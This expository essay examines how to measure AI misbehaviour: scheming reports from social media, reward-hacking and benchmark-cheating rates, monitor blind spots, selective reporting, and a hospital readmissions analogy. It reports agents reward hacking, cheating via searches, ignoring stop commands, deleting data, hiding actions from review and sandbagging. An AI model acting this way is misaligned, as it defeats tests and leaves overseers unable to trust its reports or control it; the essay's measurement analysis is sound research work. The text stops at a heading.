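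Researchers collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or surprise, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded most of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

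Shaffer Shane and colleagues' 698 cases of scheming equal about 0.4% of their 183,420 items. The abstract calls these items transcripts, but they are posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, so 0.4% is roughly the share of possibly relevant posts with decent evidence of scheming, not the rate at which AI systems scheme. Calculating that rate would require the number of interactions in which a system could have schemed, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't supply it.

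Their main finding is that credible incidents increased faster than talk about the subject. They found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the loose filter increased 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3-fold.

Does this mean that AI systems became more likely to scheme? Suppose that use of the relevant systems doubled over the period (an invented figure) and that the chance of reporting an incident rose 1.7-fold, like the posts. The true rate would then have risen by 4.9 / (2 × 1.7), or about 1.4 times. Other assumptions give other answers:

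| Growth in use | Growth in true rate, if reporting stayed the same | Growth in true rate, if reporting rose 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 2-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With the 1.7-fold correction, the conclusion reverses if use grew more than about 2.9-fold. Many of the incidents involve agents that can delete files or publish code, so the relevant use is narrower than all chatbot use. Use of such agents could have tripled in those few months, because several of these products came out then, including the open-source agent framework OpenClaw.

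The factor of 1.7 is also doubtful. More incidents lead to more posts, even if each witness is no more likely to post than before. Dividing by growth in posts and again by growth in use would then correct for the same thing twice and understate the rise in the true rate. The correction could also be too weak, because people may have learned to attach clearer screenshots, and more posts would then score 5 without any change in the systems' behavior.

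Shaffer Shane and colleagues report a p-value of about 5 in a trillion for the increase. They tested whether the daily number of incidents in their data rose, which is hardly in doubt. If we treat the incidents as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 4.9-fold increase runs from about 3.8 to 6.4. Collecting more posts would narrow that interval but not help us choose between the rows of the table.

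The scoring adds another uncertainty. Two experts scored 52 posts to validate it, and the model agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other. That is a good result for a difficult judgment, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to even one irrelevant post in 200, it would produce about 900 false reports, as many as the study found in total. The researchers prompted the model to be conservative and read the highest-scoring incidents themselves, but 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would leave 182.

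Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the increase could come from more capable models, wider adoption, changed reporting or a changed tendency to scheme. They also note that X overrepresents technology professionals, some screenshots may be fake, and people who see an incident at work often can't post about it. They think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, though they can't say by how much. Their most basic difficulty is telling scheming from malfunction. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing its own goal or may have misunderstood the request.

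Such reports are still worth collecting. Laboratory tests of scheming often use contrived situations, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. A report from ordinary use can show that a behavior also happens outside the laboratory. In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages despite several commands to stop. In another, an agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected its contribution. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents in the study, partly because few of them would make a news story.

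Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but regulators can use unusual clusters to decide where to look. Reports about AI can be used the same way if people's reporting habits stay fairly stable, because a constant bias cancels out when one month's count is divided by another's. If reports about one company's AI jumped in the week after an update, and reports about its competitors' didn't, the jump would be worth investigating even if nobody knew the true rate.

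### Rates that depend on where one looks

A controlled test solves the denominator problem because the tester knows how many runs there were, but the resulting rate may not apply elsewhere.

In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The post reports that o3, then a new OpenAI model, reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program and wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated.

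METR offers several explanations for the 43-fold difference between RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested doing so. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. Judging from METR's description of its methods, some of the difference may also reflect a more thorough search of RE-Bench. For HCAST, METR asked a language model to flag suspicious runs. For RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and then inspected every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. This inspection found far more cases.

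A different mix of tasks can produce differences of this size even if the agent is the same. Suppose an agent cheats in 50% of tasks where it can see the scoring code and in 0.5% of other tasks. If the code is visible in 60% of a benchmark's tasks, the overall rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or about 30%. If it is visible in 2% of a company's real tasks, the rate there is about 1.5%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, one needs either to know how often situations that encourage cheating occur there and adjust the test result, or to measure the rate on a sample of real traffic.

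Reported cheating rates can vary widely even on a single benchmark. Cybench is a set of computer-security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. An agent can cheat by searching the internet for a published solution. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government audit that found cheating in about 0.3% of logs and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In the paper's own study of 22 models, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when the instructions did not mention cheating.

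These percentages have different denominators, since the government audit's figure is a share of all logs and the other two are shares of successes only. Kouremetis and colleagues also used a broader definition of cheating, and they suspect that other testers' standard instructions may have discouraged it. They tested this by adding their own instructions. The share of all tasks in which models tried to cheat, successfully or not, fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with a plain request to solve the challenge legitimately, and to 8.5% with a threat of automatic failure.

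The instructions also changed which models tried to cheat most often. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat in 65% of tasks without a warning, more than any other model, but in none with the threat. Gemini 3 Flash tried in 30% of tasks without a warning, 70% with the plain request, and none with the threat. Some of this variation is noise, since each model had 23 tasks per condition, but a single cheating rate for a model would be misleading.

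How often an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

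This changes the rate and also makes counts harder to interpret. If one cheat can set off dozens more, 50 cases may be 50 separate failures or one failure that spread. The usual confidence interval assumes the failures are separate, so it is too narrow if one failure led to the others.

For current models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. These are some of its results, with the figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

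| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is the average over 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that the uncertainty is considerable. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker's results don't clearly distinguish it from GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon, though they do distinguish all three from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

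Every model faces the same scenarios, so the percentages are more reliable for comparing models than for forecasting what a customer will see. The average gives 25 scenarios equal weight, so it would match a customer's experience only if the customer's tasks had the same mix. Even the ranking may not hold in a setting very different from Gray Swan's, because Kouremetis and colleagues found that one added paragraph of instructions could reorder the models.

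### Whether optimization was the cause

Counting cases of degradation by optimization is harder than counting bad behavior, because each case requires that the behavior happened, that it was worse than before, and that optimizing the proxy made it worse. An incident report usually establishes at most the first of these.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, which the site describes as "Reports, not verified events." The language model that sorted the reports labeled only 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. It labeled 328 as sycophancy and 1,566 as overeagerness, the largest category. Training could have caused any of these behaviors. For example, an agent that rarely stops to ask may be overeager because training rewarded finished tasks, or it may have misjudged what the user wanted.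 A report can carry several labels, so the categories overlap.

Even with reward hacking, which is named for a reward, the link to training is usually an inference. Models receive no reward for their scores on METR's tests, so METR argues that a model that cheats on them probably learned in training that cheating is rewarded and carried the habit over. This is plausible, particularly since METR saw similar behavior in models from several developers. METR also mentions that a model might instead treat some of the tasks as a game in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

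Showing that the behavior got worse requires a comparison with earlier models. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than its predecessors, but it had not measured the frequency across models. Rewriting a scoring program takes skill, so an earlier model might have cheated less only because it didn't know how, which would make its lower rate a poor baseline for honesty. A fairer comparison would count how often each model tries to cheat, including failed attempts, or would use shortcuts that both models can take.

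The most serious incidents in the scheming study are among the hardest to attribute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that destroyed a live system containing two and a half years of student submissions. They say poor understanding of instructions could explain this and similar losses better than any hidden goal. If so, the agent's obedience hadn't degraded, because no earlier agent had followed such instructions better.

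A catalogue of incidents doesn't support a precise count of degradation. Counting every incident includes many ordinary errors, while counting only those with an investigated cause leaves a few cases like GPT-4o and the goblins, where a company had both the data and a reason to publish. The estimate should therefore be a wide range, with a note on how many of the cases had a comparison with an earlier system.

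### Estimating the cases that everyone missed

When two methods are used to search the same material, the overlap in what they find gives some idea of how much both missed. Ecologists use this idea, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check what share is marked. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a third of the lake's fish.

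In a small example from its post, METR applied two detection methods to RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an older Anthropic model. One picked out suspiciously high scores. The other was a monitor, a language model that read each run and flagged signs of cheating. METR's staff checked the flagged runs and confirmed five cases. Both methods caught two of these, the monitor alone caught two, and the score check alone caught one.

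The monitor found two of the three cases that the score check had found. If those three are typical, the monitor finds about two thirds of all cases, so its own four cases should be two thirds of the total:

N ≈ (4 × 3) / 2 = 6.

On this estimate, the two methods together missed one case. A common adjustment for small samples gives 5.7 instead of 6.

With so few cases, the estimate is fragile. If the two methods had each found the same number of cases but had only one in common, the formula would have given 12. A more serious problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the calculation assumes the second method is no more likely to miss a case the first missed than any other case. This is probably false. Both methods catch a blatant hack, because it produces an impossible score and the model often describes it openly, but both miss a subtle hack that raises the score slightly and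 that the model doesn't mention.

For example, suppose there are 20 hacks. Ten are blatant, and each method has a 60% chance of catching each one. Ten are subtle, and each method has a 10% chance. On average, each method finds seven cases, with 3.7 in common. The formula gives 7 × 7 / 3.7, or about 13, although there are 20. If neither method could catch subtle hacks, the estimate would be ten however many subtle hacks there were.

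More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method catches a particular case. For large samples, the formula gives about

N × (mean of p₁ × mean of p₂) / (mean of p₁p₂).

When the same cases are easy for both methods, p₁ and p₂ rise and fall together, the denominator is larger than the numerator, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if each method is best at finding cases that the other tends to miss, because the overlap is then small. METR's score check can't find hacks that failed to raise the score, so the estimate would rise if METR's monitor were especially good at finding those hacks.

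Shared blind spots still seem the bigger danger, partly because the same people did the final review for both methods. METR says recognizing a hack can require knowing the task and reading the code carefully. If the reviewers couldn't recognize a certain kind of hack, it would not count as a case even if both methods had flagged it. METR concluded from the disagreement between its methods that its counts might be significant underestimates, which seems a better reading than concluding that one case is missing. METR also didn't publish the number of runs in this comparison, so even a complete count would not give a rate.

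The method works better when the detectors fail for different reasons. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their language-model judge overlooked cheating buried in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched every transcript for telltale commands and search terms. The program doesn't get worse as transcripts get longer, so adding it should reduce the amount of cheating in long transcripts that all the detectors miss. It shouldn't help with new kinds of cheating, because it misses any kind that nobody wrote a pattern for.

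Another approach is to plant cases in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a version of a popular set of programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. The environment automatically records when an agent uses one, so no human or model has to judge. This gives a reliable count of how often agents exploit the planted loopholes. A detector could also be run on the same transcripts to measure what share of the known cases it finds. That share would replace the doubtful two thirds in the calculation above, though it would be too high if planted loopholes are easier to recognize than the ones agents discover for themselves.

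Kumar and colleagues warn against applying capture-recapture to incident databases. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. Because the sources overlap and are not random samples, the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news reports. An event that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both, and a large overlap between them would mostly reflect their reliance on the same news coverage.

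### Searches that found nothing

Catalogues also leave out cases where somebody looked for degradation and didn't find it, because there is no incident to submit. This gap would remain even if every harmful event led to a report.

Outside AI, Steven Kelman and John Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009) examined the English health service's four-hour limit on waits in hospital emergency rooms. Critics of such targets expect hospitals to neglect whatever the target leaves out, or to manipulate the figures. Kelman and Friedman found that waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects they tested for. Someone compiling stories of targets that backfired would have no reason to include this one, but estimating how often targets backfire requires cases like it as well as the failures.

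Selective reporting can greatly distort an estimate of how common degradation is. Suppose 100 teams each check whether a round of tuning harmed some unmeasured quality, and 10 find harm. If 80% of the teams that found harm publish but only 20% of the others do, readers will see 8 harmful cases and 18 harmless ones, an apparent rate of 31% instead of 10%. A catalogue of incidents would list only the 8 harmful cases.

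Finding no cases is informative only if the search could have detected them. When there are no cases in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-R1-0528 never tried to cheat in 69 runs, so its rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 4%. It also solved no more than one task under any set of instructions, so it may have lacked the skill to cheat effectively. That makes it weak evidence of good behavior, but readers of the study at least know that the model was tested and how many times, which they wouldn't learn from a list of cheating incidents.

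Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. If it does, the tracker will include models that never cheat as well as those that cheat constantly. The policy can't correct for the choice of scenarios, but readers won't have to guess how many clean results on those scenarios went unpublished.

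## Judging how severe it is: comparisons and the choice of what to report

Catalogues can make the problem look more severe than it is, even though they miss most cases, because people report serious cases more readily than trivial ones.

Suppose tuning causes 1,000 cases of degradation, 50 of them severe, and people report 40% of the severe cases and 1% of the mild ones.

| | All cases | Reported cases |
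|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 20 |
| Mild | 950 | 9.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29.5 |
| Share that are severe | 5% | 68% |

The record contains only 3% of the cases, but 68% of those are severe. Someone who relied on the record alone would think that the problem is much rarer, and the typical case much more severe, than is true.

Correcting only one of these errors can be worse than correcting neither. An analyst who knew that the record held 3% of all cases might multiply every count in it by 34 and estimate 680 severe cases, which is further from the true 50 than the raw count of 20. The analyst has to know how the chance of a report depends on severity, because the two kinds of case need separate corrections, 20 / 0.40 and 9.5 / 0.01.

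METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has this difficulty. It lists 44 incidents in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, in which METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and chose the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its new models, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

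METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Deception could be much less common among all the cheating METR found than in this list, because deceptive cases are more interesting than clumsy ones and so more likely to be listed.

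The list could also make the problem look milder than it is. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been the least likely to be listed. If severe cases in the invented example were so well hidden that people reported only 0.5% of them, they would make up less than 3% of reported cases, compared with 5% of all cases.

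MALT, a set of labeled agent transcripts that METR released in 2025, has a similar gap. It includes 103 runs in which models hacked rewards without being prompted to. METR also searched its existing runs for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, and found no severe examples, but it warns that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether severe cases are easier or harder to notice. Few people overlook a deleted database, but an agent that falsifies a result may do more damage because nobody notices.

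### The worst of twenty

Selection can exaggerate severity even in a single careful study where nobody hides anything. Suppose a developer measures 20 qualities of an assistant before and after a round of tuning, and the tuning affected none of them. Every measured change is then noise, whose typical size is the *standard error*. If the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally large for each quality, the worst of the 20 will on average appear to have fallen by about 1.9 standard errors. The chance that at least one of them passes a one-sided 5% test for a decline is

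1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each version answers 500 separate questions per quality and gets about 70% of them right, the standard error of the difference between their scores on that quality is 2.9 percentage points.

| Qualities checked | Expected fall in the worst one | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 23% |
| 20 | 5.4 points | 64% |
| 100 | 7.3 points | 99% |

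A five-point fall in accuracy on medication questions would be alarming if medication had been the only topic tested, but unremarkable as the worst result out of 20. Testing more topics makes a large drop in one of them more likely by chance, though less so because real qualities tend to rise and fall together to some extent. But an analyst can also choose among user groups, time periods and scoring rules, so it's easy to make 20 comparisons without noticing.

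Picking the worst result exaggerates real losses too. If all 20 qualities had truly fallen by 2.9 points, the worst would appear to have fallen by about 8.3.

A common response is to divide the 5% threshold by 20, which brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%. This helps establish whether any quality fell, but not how far. Under the stricter threshold, a measured fall must exceed eight points to count as a finding, so a true loss of three points can pass only if noise makes it look more than twice as large.

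To estimate the size of the loss, the developer should choose the quality on one sample and measure it on another. One way is to split each set of 500 questions in half, pick the quality that worsened most on the first half, and report its change on the second. If tuning changed nothing, the chosen quality would, on average, look nearly eight points worse on the first half and unchanged on the second. If there was a real loss, the second half would show its true size on average. The estimate would be less precise, because using 250 questions instead of 500 raises the standard error from 2.9 to 4.1 points.

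Writing new questions avoids that drawback. Collecting new answers to the old questions isn't enough, because some of those questions happen to suit the earlier version, and that chance advantage would carry over into the second measurement.

### Hospital readmissions and deaths

A fresh sample makes the measured change more trustworthy, but not the assumption about what would have happened anyway. A long dispute over American hospitals shows how much that assumption can matter.

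In 2010, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. Medicare is the public insurance program that covers most Americans over 65. The penalties began in October 2012 and initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The readmission rate is a proxy for good care that leaves out deaths. A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so a hospital could improve its score by sending away people who needed a bed. Medicare had recorded deaths for years before the program, so researchers had a better baseline than most AI developers have for qualities the developers weren't tracking.

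Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy (2017) made the case for harm in their editorial *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths*. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.9% in 2008 to 9.2% in 2014. These rates are *risk-adjusted*, meaning they come from a statistical model intended to remove the effect of differences in how ill the patients were.

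The estimate of harm from the program depends on what the death rate would have been without it. Fonarow and colleagues calculated 5,008 excess deaths in 2014 by assuming the rate would have stayed at its 2008 level. They also pointed out that it had been falling for a decade before the program and would have reached 6.6% by 2014 if the decline had continued. However, their own figures show that the rate rose from 7.9% to 8.1% between 2008 and 2009, before Congress passed the law, and assuming that this rise would have continued gives a third estimate.

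| Assumption about deaths without the program | Expected rate in 2014 | Excess | Excess deaths in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier decline continues | 6.6% | 2.6 points | About 10,000 |
| The rate stays at its 2008 level | 7.9% | 1.3 points | About 5,000 |
| The increase from 2008 to 2009 continues | 9.1% | 0.1 points | About 400 |

The observed rate is 9.2% in every row. The expected rate in the last row is unreliable because it extrapolates the difference between two rounded numbers over several years, and rounding alone could move it by 0.6 points either way. A longer series is needed. Two large studies in 2018 used one but reached opposite conclusions.

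In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) calculated monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 for about 4 million heart failure hospitalizations and for the other two conditions. They fitted a line to the months before the program and tested whether its slope changed when Congress announced the program or when the penalties began. The heart failure death rate after discharge was already rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the program. It rose by 0.010 points a month between the announcement and the penalties, and by 0.006 afterwards, but neither change in slope was statistically significant. A more flexible analysis dated the start of the rise to 2007. Khera and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of harm.

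Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, divided 8.3 million hospitalizations between 2005 and 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before the program's announcement and two after. The death rate after discharge for heart failure rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two early periods, by 0.49 points after the announcement, and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began. Both later increases were significantly larger than the early one. The death rate for pneumonia also rose faster after the announcement, while the rate for heart attack fell.

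The two studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. Wadhera and colleagues reported that heart failure deaths rose by 0.22 points more after the announcement than the early trend implied. Over a 30-month period, this corresponds to a slope increase of about 0.015 points a month. Khera and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the same change runs from −0.002 to 0.015, so their data are compatible with no effect and only just compatible with the effect Wadhera and colleagues reported.

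The two early periods also give only one measurement of the trend, so they can't show whether it was bending. Suppose deaths were flat until the start of 2007 and then rose in a straight line, with no effect from the program. If the early periods differed by 0.27 points, the next increase would be 0.36 points, because deaths were flat for most of the first period. The bend would then explain 0.09 of the 0.22 points, leaving more than half unexplained.

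Other comparisons with the earlier trend are mixed. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that mortality among white heart failure patients was 0.67 percentage points higher than projected. The excess among Black patients was 0.30 points, but neither that excess nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Pneumonia mortality was close to the projection in both groups, unlike in Wadhera and colleagues' study.

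Much of the disagreement comes from which deaths researchers count. Heart failure deaths after discharge were rising, but deaths in the hospital fell from 4.3% of patients in 2006 to 3.5% in 2014, before risk adjustment. If hospitals keep very ill patients alive long enough to go home, or send them to hospice care, some deaths that would have occurred in the hospital are counted after discharge instead. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase, relative to the earlier trend, in deaths within 45 days of *admission*, a measure that includes deaths in the hospital. Khera and colleagues found that combined risk-adjusted deaths during and after the stay declined for all three conditions.

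The same issue affects *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, which used a registry of 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. Thirty-day mortality rose from 7.2% before the program to 8.6% once penalties applied. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, objects in its *Mandated report* (2018) that the registry study left out deaths in the hospital, and that the increase was no longer significant when the researchers removed hospice patients, whose numbers had doubled.

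MedPAC also compared hospitals with one another. Those that reduced readmissions more than average tended to have slightly better trends in deaths. An earlier study by Dharmarajan and colleagues, which MedPAC summarizes, found a correlation of 0.066 for heart failure, which is very weak but also links falling readmissions with falling deaths. Fonarow and colleagues had already objected to this kind of evidence, arguing that the damage might occur at hospitals that failed to reduce readmissions and lost money to penalties, so an analysis has to include every hospital exposed to the policy.

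The health economist Atul Gupta took that point into account by comparing hospitals according to how likely they were to face a penalty, as he describes in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* Some hospitals receive penalties after an unlucky spell and would improve anyway, for the same reason that the worst of 20 qualities looks better on a second test. Gupta therefore predicted penalties using data from 2006 and 2007, well before the program began. He found no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia, and somewhat fewer deaths from heart attacks. The published version, Gupta (2021), *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, also reports the decrease in heart attack deaths. His design would miss any harm that was equally large at every hospital, because comparing hospitals would cancel it out.

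The program seems unlikely to have caused most of the 1.3-point rise, but a smaller effect is possible and would still matter. Given the number of patients implied by Fonarow and colleagues' estimate, an effect of 0.22 points would mean about 850 deaths a year. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, from 2023, still describes the debate as ongoing.

### What a baseline has to contain

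Testing several older versions of a chat assistant would show whether its performance was already declining before a change in the reward. If accuracy on medication questions had already been falling by a point with each update, a two-point fall after the change would be only one point worse than expected.

A baseline should also show how much the measurement varies when nothing important has changed. Khera and colleagues found clear seasonal variation in both deaths and readmissions, so a difference between one January and the following July could have reflected only the season. An assistant's users also ask different questions during exams or after a news event, and the assistant's behavior can vary within a single deployment. Suppose weekly accuracy varies for such reasons with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one week before an update and one week after has a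 standard deviation of 2.1 points, however many answers the developer grades. Averaging eight weeks on each side reduces it to about 0.75 points, if the weeks are independent.

Both sides of a comparison have to be measured the same way. In the readmissions program, a change in measurement affected the *proxy*. Medicare's risk adjustment uses the diagnoses on past claims to predict how many patients will return, then compares the actual number with that prediction. In January 2011, Medicare began encouraging hospitals to use a new claims format with room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten, which made patients look sicker on paper. If 20% of patients return and the formula's prediction rises from 20% to 22%, the adjusted rate falls from 20% to about 18%, even though the same patients returned.

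Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The decline beyond the earlier trend shrank by 48%, from 1.04 to 0.54 points a year. This kind of error can also hide harm. Khera and colleagues' raw figures show heart failure deaths after discharge rising by 1.8 points, while their risk-adjusted slopes add up to a rise of only about 0.7. Some of the difference probably reflects sicker patients, since MedPAC found that hospitals were admitting fewer milder cases, but more thorough coding would also make the adjusted rise too small.

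A change in categories can make quality seem to decline when it hasn't. New coding instructions moved some patients from the pneumonia group to the group for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), another lung condition. In 2017, death rates appeared to rise in both groups, although MedPAC found that the combined rate had fallen slightly, from 14.0% to 13.9%. Moving patients can raise both groups' average death rates if those patients are at lower risk than most pneumonia patients but at higher risk than most COPD patients.

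The grader for a language model is often another language model, and a developer who upgrades the grader between two tests has the same problem. A *frozen grader*, a scoring procedure that stays unchanged between measurements, avoids this. If the old grader no longer exists, the new one can score the saved answers from both versions of the model being tested. The questions should be comparable too, since an assistant that attracts harder questions can look less accurate without getting worse. Running an archived model on the same questions, or keeping a control group of users on the old version, helps separate a change in the model from a change in the questions.

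A severity claim needs both the absolute and the relative change. Fonarow and colleagues write that heart failure mortality could have been expected to be 33% lower than the observed rate if the old decline had continued. The observed rate was 9.2% and the expected rate was 6.6%, a gap of 2.6 points. That gap is 28% of the observed rate and 39% of the expected rate, and it is 33% only as a share of the 2008 rate. Giving all three rates avoids the confusion. The 175% rise in "goblin" would be the same whether mentions rose from 4 to 11 per million answers or from 4 to 11 per hundred.

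Relative and absolute changes can also rank two groups differently. A 10% reduction lowers a readmission rate of 20% by two points but a rate of 10% by only one. The conditions and hospitals covered by the program started with higher readmission rates than the others. Their rates then fell by more points, which looked like evidence that the penalties worked. When Ody and colleagues accounted for the higher starting rates as well as the change in coding, the difference between the groups' reductions was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

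### Questions to put to a severity claim

Suppose someone says that an update made an assistant "30% worse" on medication questions. These questions would help to establish what that means:

- Is it 30% of the right answers or of the errors? Accuracy falling from 90% to 63% fits the description, but so do errors rising from 10% to 13%.
- How many other topics, user groups and time periods did someone look at before choosing this one, and does the 30% come from fresh questions?
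- If the claim rests on examples, who picked them, and what did the cases they passed over look like?
- What was happening to accuracy over the previous few versions?
- How far does the figure move between two ordinary weeks without an update?
- Did the same grader score both versions, on comparable questions?
- Has the loss merely moved? If the old version refused difficult questions and the new one attempts them, a larger share of its answers may be wrong even though more users get a right one.
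- Would this method have caught the worst cases, such as a wrong answer so convincing that the grader accepted it?
- What range of effects fits the data? A developer who replies that there was "no significant change" should answer this too, because the range may include a loss large enough to matter.

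## Judging whether harm grows steadily with optimization

If a round of tuning lowered an assistant's accuracy by three points, half as much tuning would not necessarily have lowered it by 1.5 points. It might have left accuracy unchanged or even improved it.

Suppose an assistant's quality is 2d − d², where d is the optimization strength. The middle column of the table shows this curve, and the columns on either side show two others that start and end at the same values.

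| Strength | Steady decline | Rise, then fall | Flat, then drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

An observer who sees only strengths 0 and 3 would report a steady loss of one unit per step for all three curves. That is right only for the first curve, where any optimization does harm. The developer should stop at 1 on the second curve, and optimizing up to 2 does no harm on the third.

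The first and third curves are both monotone, since quality never improves, but only the first is steady. So even a developer who knows that the harm is monotone doesn't know how much damage a little optimization would do.

A third measurement helps only if it is taken at the right optimization strength. At strength 2, the second and third curves are both at 0, so measuring at 0, 2 and 3 wouldn't distinguish them. The theorem on unmentioned attributes doesn't determine the curve's shape either, because it concerns only where optimization ends up.

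### Why the record tends to look monotone

Most published cases involve systems that developers had already optimized heavily, such as released chatbots. Someone who started measuring the second curve at strength 1 would see 1, 0 and −3, and might conclude that optimization had been harmful from the start.

Results for intermediate versions also tend to go unpublished, because nobody has a reason to write about a version that behaves much like the last one. The missing results can hide quite different paths from the first version to the last. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested whether models abandon a correct answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In the Tülu 3 family, models did this most after the first stage of post-training, in which they imitate example answers, and less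 after the next stage, which trains on preferences. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Someone who compared only Tülu 3's base model with its final version would see an increase and miss the partial recovery. The stages are different kinds of training rather than increasing amounts of one kind, so neither path shows how harm changes with optimization strength.

The same objection applies to a third habit, treating a later release as more optimized, because releases rarely differ only in how much training they had. Even accurate misbehavior rates for successive releases therefore can't isolate the effect of optimization.

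### Stopping early hides the worst of the curve

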